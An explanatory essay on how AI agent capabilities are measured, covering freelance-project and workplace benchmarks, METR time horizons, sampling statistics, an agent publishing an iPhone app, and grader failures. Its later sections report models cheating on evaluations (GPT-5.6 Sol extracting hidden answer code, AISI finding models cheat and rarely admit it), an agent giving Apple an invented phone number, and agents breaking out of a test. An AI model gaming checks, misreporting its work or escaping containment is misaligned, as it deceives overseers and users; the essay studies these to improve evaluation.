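*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Most are outside ordinary programming, and they include animations, architectural drawings, product designs and games. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

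The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open or videos far shorter than the client had ordered. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The projects are long and varied, and there is no automatic test for whether a client would like an animation, so the rise in scores is strong evidence that recent progress isn't limited to work that has such tests.

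A score of 41.3% may also be closer to human level than it looks, because the agent has to match one particular professional, and a second professional wouldn't always manage that. If two equally good freelancers never tied, each would beat the other half the time. Ties count in the agent's favour, so an equally good freelancer would score somewhat above 50%, but probably well below 100%.

The projects are still more self-contained than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or being part of a team, and work that takes a long time to show results, such as improving a website's position in search results. The brief and files for each project had also been enough for one freelancer to finish it. An agent that does well on the index has shown that it can carry out a commission, but it hasn't had to find out what the client wants.

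### Agents at work inside AI companies

Evaluators can study what agents do in ordinary work instead of designing realistic tasks. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company uses an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions with coding agents, and groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. "Researchers" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects.

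OpenAI published a second report under the same title on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varied even more by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. The other 75% includes tasks that agents completed after someone stepped in, so Udinmwen (2026) misreads the result in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* by calling it a 75% failure rate.

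Such help was common. In the September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, the total success rate, with or without help, would be above 70%. A company that wants to leave an agent alone overnight needs the unassisted rate, but a company whose engineers will be at their desks anyway would also want the total.

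These figures also leave out some of the work, because the September analysis excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a third of all tasks were uncertain, a reported success rate of 46% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 31% and 64%. The uncertain tasks probably include many where quality is hard to judge, so even data from actual work can favour tasks that are easy to check.

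Researchers also decide what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that these decisions may have changed. A shift toward routine tasks could in principle explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%. If agents always completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, increasing the routine share of delegated tasks from 26% to 72% would raise overall success from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. That shift probably didn't happen, because the September report describes researchers delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. If tasks within each band also got harder, the rise would understate the agents' progress.

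Some of OpenAI's evidence comes from attendance at office hours rather than from classifying sessions. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Colleagues attribute this to coding agents, which are good at troubleshooting the company's research systems. The decline doesn't provide a success rate, but it suggests that researchers get usable answers from the agents.

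OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human help and specifies no success rate. An agent that finishes only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone could therefore meet it, although readers might expect an "intern" to be more dependable.

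The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Its 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which company's agents are better.

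Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although agents were automating some components of the work while people remained involved. Both findings can be true because speeding up one stage doesn't help much if the next still has to wait for a person or a computer.

### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

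METR's graph of time horizons has had far more influence than any of this workplace data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But according to Newsroom America, OpenAI wrote in November that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. People disagree about what the difference means.

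Naam argues that it shows the charts are wrong. He estimated the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time in actual work at OpenAI and at Google, using the Gemini 4 Argon model card for Google. METR-style horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google. For the best models on 1 September, he calculated a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

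The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer than the larger ones, which partly reflect a comparison between different models. Even with these, a company that expected a METR-style horizon of six or seven hours to hold for its own work could find that its agents were equally reliable only on jobs of about ten minutes.

One objection is that Naam estimated the METR-style horizons indirectly, by converting them from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success is also well beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure. This affects the figures of 133 and 177 more than those of 33 and 41.

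Impossible requests could also explain part of the gap. METR removes broken tasks from its collection, but researchers sometimes ask for things that no agent could do alone, perhaps because the data don't exist or somebody else has to give permission. Such requests greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 80% success at any task length.

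A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with each band represented by its geometric midpoint, gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to the 12 that Naam's ratios imply. If some requests were impossible, the agent's success rate on the others must have been higher, and its horizon on them longer:

| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
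|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

If 15% of requests were impossible, Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 16, and if 30% were, it would fall to 7. Impossible requests can therefore account for much of the gap, but not all of it unless they are very common.

Researchers' choices about which tasks to delegate could distort the comparison in either direction. They may keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the agent look better than it is. But it could look worse than it is if they do quick, easy jobs themselves and delegate the tedious ones, or try an agent on something unlikely to work because they lose little if it fails.

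METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. In its original paper, METR reported that its contractors, who were new to the project, took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on problems in METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a task OpenAI rates at 12 minutes might count as 1 to 3.6 hours by METR's measure. This difference alone would reduce the ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7.

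These objections weaken Naam's claim that the charts are wrong about what AI can do, but they support his warning about how people read the charts. A company compares an agent with its own engineers, who know the database. If METR's task times are much longer than the time those engineers would need, the company will overestimate the agent even if METR made no mistake.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast, would predict. A constant difference in how the two sides measure human time can't explain this, because it would affect both months equally.

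The choice of 80% may explain much of it, however. The same rough calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had grown to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon had grown to only 16 minutes. Agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve became flatter. These horizons depend on extending the curve to tasks shorter than two hours, and data on those tasks might change the results. But they suggest that agents at OpenAI became able to do much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Impossible requests would produce the same pattern. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent needs to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

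### Work that requires judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes judgement tasks whose results no program can score. Its title describes AI capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are relevant to whether AI could take over AI research, because a researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running and whether an argument for it is sound.

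Models have still improved at these tasks. METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If the bar is a minimum standard, this is consistent with the finding that none of the designs were useful. But these verbal grades are too few to measure how fast models are improving, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. Collecting more data is slow because experts have to read and score every result.

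Models should improve faster on checkable work because a program can supply the millions of scores that reinforcement learning needs. This is possible for code or mathematics, but it can take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. The features that keep messy tasks out of benchmarks therefore also keep them out of much of the training. Sayash Kapoor, whose work on open-world evaluations makes a similar criticism of benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that it was no surprise that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

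However, much of the work that requires judgement depends on skills that models can practise. Someone who designs an evaluation has to write code, run trial experiments and notice when a result makes no sense. The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that progress carries over to work that has no automatic check, although its projects come with a client's brief and so are much better defined than choosing a research direction.

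The Rundown AI reports that METR, in an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November, measured progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and the gains may not extend to research with less clear goals.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will remove the need for people. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He points to programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and have become only moderately faster. On this view, an agent could complete every task in a migration, but someone at the company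 would still have to decide what the new system was for and which old records to discard.

His argument assumes that the work in between will stay hard to hand over. Researchers at OpenAI are less sure. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers asked about. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

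## How far success on some tasks carries over to others

A company that tries an agent on a few past migrations wants to know how it will do on the next fifty. Long tasks are expensive to write, run and grade, so evaluators usually have few of them but want to draw conclusions about a whole class of work. How reliable those conclusions are depends on how many different tasks they used and how closely success at one kind of task correlates with success at another.

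### Ten tasks or a hundred

Suppose an agent would complete half of all the migrations the company could give it. If the company picks ten at random and runs the agent once on each, the score has a 95% margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so anything from two to eight successes would be unsurprising. With a hundred migrations, the margin is about 10 points.

Running the agent ten times on each of ten migrations also produces a hundred results, but they are much weaker evidence of how it will do on other migrations. The agent might always pass a third of the migrations, always fail another third and have mixed results on the rest, as GPT-5 does on METR tasks near its horizon. Repeated runs would then average out the luck in the mixed third, but the overall success rate would still depend on which ten migrations the company picked.

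With *n* tasks and *r* runs of each, the variance of the score is B/*n* + W/(*n* × *r*). B is the variance in the success rate from task to task, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. If the agent has an even chance on the mixed third, B is 1/6 and W is 1/12:

| Test | Total runs | 95% margin around a true rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 migrations, one run each | 10 | 31 points |
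| 10 migrations, ten runs each | 100 | 26 points |
| 10 migrations, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 25 points |
| 100 migrations, one run each | 100 | 10 points |

Tasks may also not be independent. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families. If the families were all the same size and the tasks in each always passed or failed together, the margin of error would be 11 points, compared with 6.5 for 228 independent tasks. Both figures also assume that the tasks were chosen at random from the kind of work being predicted. A company's old migrations may not represent its future ones if they all date from before it bought its largest rival and took over that rival's databases.

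### Hands-on tasks in schools

Schools faced the same problem around 1990, when they began testing pupils with practical work. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, studied science tasks for fifth- and sixth-grade pupils. The pupils had to find out which of three paper towels soaked up the most water, identify the contents of six sealed boxes by wiring circuits to them, and test whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry places, and light or dark ones. For comparison, the researchers also analysed a set of mathematics tasks, a California state science test, and practical job tests for Navy machinist's mates and Marine Corps riflemen.

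The choice of examiner made almost no difference. The largest source of error was that different pupils did well on different tasks. One pupil might do well with the bugs and badly with the towels, while another did the reverse.

| Test | Variation due to the pairing of person and task | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed for a reliability of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science study | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
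| Mathematics study | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science test | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Reliability here runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a ranking based on a few tasks would match a ranking based on every possible task. If one task has reliability *r*, then *n* tasks have reliability *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). In the science study, *r* is 0.15, so 23 tasks have a reliability of 3.45/4.3, or 0.80.

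Test designers would need fewer tasks if the tasks were more alike, but Shavelson and colleagues warn that such tasks would cover less of the subject. Even the six boxes, which the researchers made as alike as they could, produced quite different rankings of the pupils.

Some of the variation came from the day rather than the task. When 26 pupils did two of the science tasks in May and again in October, many did better on one task the first time and on the other the second time. These shifts accounted for 59% of the variation, compared with 32% for lasting differences between tasks. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later re-analysis, confirmed that both mattered. Evaluators can separate the effects of day and task more easily for an agent, because they can reset it and have it repeat a task without remembering the earlier attempt. The task seems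 to matter more for agents, since all of an agent's runs on a METR task usually had the same result.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the same statistics to more than 30,000 runs on 22 agent benchmarks. Rankings of complete agents were very reliable (0.94 to 0.99), but rankings of the models inside them were much less reliable (0.15 to 0.84) because some models did well with one set of surrounding software and badly with another. Evaluators had typically tried only two or three sets of software per benchmark, so adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10.

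Adding more tasks of the same kind also can't cancel out an advantage a model has on one benchmark, because the advantage affects every task in it. Hardy and colleagues calculate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings on general agent work from 0.44 to 0.75. These projections apply to rankings, not success rates, and only to work that resembles the existing benchmarks. Still, the company would probably learn more from ten migrations in ten departments than from ten in one.

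### A common factor in benchmark scores

A model's abilities largely rise and fall together, which could let evaluators use a less varied set of tasks. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

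Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which uses a different collection of scores, the share is almost 70%. It is about half in a third collection, analyzed in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where many scores were missing and had to be estimated.

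The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this common factor into a score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the item-response theory that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. The method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

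A strong common factor doesn't show that getting better at one task makes a model better at another. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged six to sixteen because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks and found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%, so release date is only part of the explanation.

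Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the rest. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI points to a second, much smaller factor as evidence for the contingent world. This factor mainly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, matching what Anthropic had worked on. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because the second factor was barely larger than chance would produce.

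Zhu also tested whether a single factor is enough to predict results. Four of the 12 benchmarks were meant to represent paid professional or agentic work, but they didn't form a factor of their own. With the prediction methods that fitted best, three factors predicted a model's score on a left-out economic benchmark slightly better than one did, though with others they did worse. A single number therefore seems to leave out a little useful information.

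In a deep world, the company can expect an agent that gets better at mathematics to get better at working out undocumented status codes too, but in a contingent world the agent will do so only if its developer trains it on similar puzzles.

### Horizons in different fields

Abilities can also improve together while remaining at very different levels. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) estimated 50% time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Where METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks, then calculated the horizon that would produce that score. These estimates are rough, especially for horizons much shorter or longer than a benchmark's typical task.

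In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were growing about as fast but were 40 to 100 times shorter. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

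The better coding models were also better at using a computer, but a model that could do an hour-long programming task might fail at a one-minute computer-use task. A correlation between the two skills would have hidden this gap. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failed examples on one computer-use benchmark, according to its creators. That would be easy to fix, but METR notes that it may not explain similarly poor results on a benchmark where models could read a web page's underlying structure.

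In some fields, the length of a task has little effect on whether a model succeeds. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR found no useful time horizon for video questions, probably because a question about a long video needs no more steps than one about a short video.

The nine benchmarks cover only a small part of human work. METR points out that they barely touch the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026), Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures with the arrival of reasoning models, but cautions that all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easy. The fourth, which allows a model five attempts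 to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

### No natural scale

Even if newer models are better at nearly everything, it is hard to say how much better. Suppose one agent completes 60% of a set of migrations and another completes 40%. The first is probably better at migrations, but it isn't 50% more capable in any useful sense, because on an easier set they might have scored 90% and 80%.

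Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point gain on the ECI, which accounts for benchmark difficulty, should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. That spacing comes from the S-shaped curve that the index assumes for every benchmark. If someone stretched the upper half of the scale and bent the curves to match, the index would predict exactly the same benchmark scores and keep the models in the same order, but the latest gains would look larger.

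Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, unlike the ECI, whose scale Epoch AI fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But if hours measured capability itself, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours to Opus 4.6 at about 12 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing combined. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the same step is an ordinary improvement of about 6 points, less than a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

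One explanation is that the time people need rises steeply with difficulty. A mathematics student may solve in an hour what would take a schoolchild months of study, without being hundreds of times more able. If so, steady improvement in a model would look exponential when measured in human hours. There is also a case for the opposite view, because employers pay for labour by the hour, and an agent that can do jobs twice as long may be worth a lot more to them. But that is an argument about economic value, which also depends on prices, reliability and how much checking the work needs.

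Whether AI capability in general is growing exponentially therefore depends on the choice of scale, and the tests don't determine which scale to use. Narrower questions, such as how many migrations in a hundred an agent finishes without help, don't have this problem, because the count means the same thing at 10 as at 90.

### Publishing an iPhone app

Open-world evaluations use the fewest tasks, often just one that an agent attempts once. Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run them regularly. In its first experiment, an agent had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers cared less about the programming than about the rest of the process, in which the agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's questionnaires and deal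 with reviewers it didn't control.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents over long periods. It had full control of a virtual Mac and its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. It could ask for help, and someone checked on it once a day. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in computing charges. Two dry runs, which stopped before submitting anything to Apple, exposed several faults in the setup.

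Models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, so the researchers told the agent that this was an evaluation. They also told it to avoid unnecessary requests for help but said it could hand over things like CAPTCHAs, because they thought it might otherwise be too reluctant to ask. Knowing about the test matters less here than in a test of good behaviour, because an agent can't fake the ability to publish an app.

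The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's security measures, the requirement that a person approve the release, and a crash of OpenClaw. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it had received earlier. When a team member suggested using them again, the agent searched its files, found a different access key and used that.

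The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 was for building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. The researchers found in the logs that the agent, without being asked, had cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by handing the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes.

They also found that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number, from a range reserved for fiction, instead of asking for a real one. The instruction to avoid unnecessary requests may have encouraged this. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store page has a badly formatted screenshot.

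### What one success can prove

The experiment showed that an agent could get an app into the App Store with very little help, but a single success gives almost no information about how often it would succeed. At the usual 5% significance level, one success in one attempt rules out only true success rates below 5%. Three successes in three independent attempts would rule out rates below about 37%.

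For some purposes, occasional success is enough. A 5% success rate would be useless to a company with one customer database, but a spammer with that rate would publish one app for every twenty submissions, at a cost of about $500 for building and submitting all twenty. That is why Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before they published it.

One success is also little evidence that an agent can do a wide range of tasks. The app was deliberately simple, and Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the agent never had to answer criticism or correct a rejected app. A few such runs can't show which of two agents is better either, because one agent's results may vary more from run to run than the two agents' results differ from each other.

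A single failure doesn't prove that a model can't do a task, because another attempt might succeed, but the details can still be informative. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent nearly 80 hours stuck in one part of Pokémon Red, a game most children can finish in about 25 hours. The record of those 80 hours shows much more about the model's weaknesses than a score of zero would have.

Because so much depends on the details of one run, Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to state exactly what a success would show. People argued about Anthropic's C compiler partly because this hadn't been made clear. The compiler was impressive evidence that agents could work productively for two weeks on a well-specified project, but a user complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", the traditional beginner's program. Evaluators should also record when and why people step in. Treating the OpenClaw crash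 as a technical fault rather than the agent's failure was a judgement that readers should be able to dispute.

The other recommendations are to do dry runs first, have a second agent watch for problems during the run, and study and publish the logs afterward. The second agent might have caught the phone number before Apple received it. Publishing the logs helps because a long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, and no single team will notice everything in them.

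Finally, they should report the cost and, where they can afford it, the success rate over many attempts. The $975 spent waiting for Apple would have paid to build and submit another 39 apps, though Apple would have had to review them all.

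## What a recorded pass or failure can hide

A benchmark would have recorded only a pass for the iPhone app, despite the invented phone number and the useless sound switch. An agent can pass because the grader was weak, because it exploited the grader instead of doing the task, or because somebody helped. It can also fail for many reasons other than lack of capability.

### Graders that accept bad work

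Peng and colleagues cite an audit by Huang and colleagues (2026), in which an AI judge re-examined runs that automatic checks had graded. The judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from checks written for the purpose, and with 32.4% when the benchmark took its tests from a pull request, as SWE-bench does.

The judge may have been wrong in some of these cases, so 32.4% isn't an error rate. Mistakes can also cancel out in the overall score. If the tests wrongly passed 16% of runs and wrongly failed another 16%, the agent's score would be correct even though nearly a third of the verdicts were wrong. But evaluators can't count on this, and small differences become hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues warn that errors on this scale could obscure a small horizon residual, and ChainSWE's residual came from a difference of only three percentage points.

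Checks written specifically for a task can also pass bad work. *Veritas* (2026) tested the graders of several benchmarks by submitting work that should fail. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with hand-written checks for each one, the reference solution still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks after the researchers removed one block of changes from it. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work at a command line, the graders for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output. An AI agent did part of this audit by reading the graders' code, but the researchers counted a fault only after the real grader accepted the bad work.

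About a third of DeepSWE's tasks therefore had a gap, while the purpose-written checks in the other audit were rarely disputed. The two results are compatible because a gap produces a false pass only when an agent submits work with a fault that the gap lets through, so gaps do more harm when agents look for them.

### How false passes distort a low score

Suppose a grader passes every good migration and also 10% of the bad ones. An agent that completes 5% of migrations will then record a score of 14.5% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), and only about a third of its passes will be genuine. The same grader hardly affects the score of a strong agent:

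| True success rate | Recorded score | Share of passes that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.8% | 17% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 28% | 71% |
| 60% | 64% | 94% |

False passes also hide progress. If a new agent doubles the share of migrations actually completed from 5% to 10%, the recorded score rises only from 14.5% to 19%.

Evaluators can correct the score if they know the rate of false passes, *f*. The true rate is (recorded score − *f*)/(1 − *f*), which here gives 5%. But when the true rate is low, a small error in *f* can change the estimate a lot. If they took *f* to be 5% instead of 10%, they would estimate a true rate of 10%, double the real one. The simplest protection is to check some passes by hand. Of 20 passes by the weak agent, about 13 would be false.

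### Work aimed at the grader

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit loopholes in its training tasks, a behavior that CAISI and others call reward hacking. Models also exploit loopholes in tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

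The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress.

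None of these rules reliably measures the model's capability. METR's usual rule assumes that a model that cheated couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting the runs as successes assumes that it could. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval stretches to nearly six years of full-time work. METR considered none of the figures robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

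A company that would use the model as it is should count cheating as failure, because an agent that fakes a migration hasn't done the job. An evaluator who wants to know what the model could do without cheating should close the loophole and run the task again. METR thinks that prompts and task instructions can also influence how often a model cheats.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes security tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters within stated limits. An automated monitor checked the record of each run for rule breaches. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the details of training also matter.

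Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. Models often didn't admit to cheating or mention it in their written reasoning, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind its published results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected them. Evaluators can't give a stronger assurance, because they can't count cheating they didn't notice.

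The harm can also go beyond a misleading score, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026.

### Help from people

Evaluators can record human help more easily than cheating, but they can still underestimate its effect. If they simply count interventions, they give restarting a crashed server the same weight as telling the agent to "check the dates again". The restart tells the agent nothing about the migration, while the hint tells it that there is an error and where to look, which may have been the hardest part of the job. A person who picks the best of ten attempts is also helping, because recognising a good migration takes skill.

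Evaluators could save a copy of the project before each human intervention, then let the agent continue from that copy several times without help. If the agent usually recovers, the intervention only saved it some time. If it never does, the agent passed partly because of the person's help.

### Failures with other causes

Graders also fail good work. *Back to Basics* (2026) graded agents' work on websites with programmed checks, which examined the requests each site's server had received, and with an AI judge, which also looked at screenshots and a written standard. Both were over 98% accurate on 549 test cases, but they often disagreed about the agents' runs. The judge passed 201 runs that the checks failed, and the checks passed 52 that the judge failed. People reviewed 36 of the 201 and agreed with the judge on 34. If those 36 were representative, the checks had failed about 190 successful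 runs. People also reviewed 24 of the 52 and agreed with the checks on 19, so the judge made mistakes as well. An agent can reach the right result by a route that a check's author didn't expect, and test cases that all follow the expected route don't reveal this problem.

Sometimes the task is broken. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's security tests impossible to solve, so the model's failure on the intended task was no evidence about its skill. The model tried so persistently to get around the obstacle that it set off a security alert at AISI.

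An agent may also run out of time or computing budget. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. The score depended on the quality of the solution, so both could keep improving their work. As Peng and colleagues note, agents led when the total time was short, but people gained more from extra time. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. An evaluator who tested at only one of these budgets could have reached the wrong conclusion about the others. Those agents are now obsolete, but the choice of budget can still affect the results.

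AISI researchers found a similar dependence on computing budget in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at the lower limit may just need more tokens.

The budget is only one part of elicitation. To improve the rest, evaluators read failed runs on separate practice tasks and remove obstacles unrelated to the skill they want to measure. Evaluators can also mistake a refusal for an inability, which is presumably why OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one.

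### Why a failure is weaker evidence

A genuine success shows that the agent can do the task under some conditions, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with another prompt, a larger budget or a second attempt.

Better elicitation makes a failure more informative. Suppose a capable agent completes a migration 30% of the time with a careless setup and 90% of the time with a careful one, and an incapable agent never does. If evaluators initially think an agent is equally likely to be capable or incapable, a failure with the careless setup leaves a 41% chance that it is capable, compared with 9% after a failure with the careful setup.

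An agent can fail a task many times in a row and still be able to do it. One that succeeds 10% of the time will fail 20 independent attempts in a row about 12% of the time. But a user who can recognise a success and keeps trying has a 90% chance of getting one from that agent within 22 attempts.

A score of zero also hides how close the agent came to succeeding. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting partial progress and avoiding tasks so hard that even the stage scores predict near-zero success.

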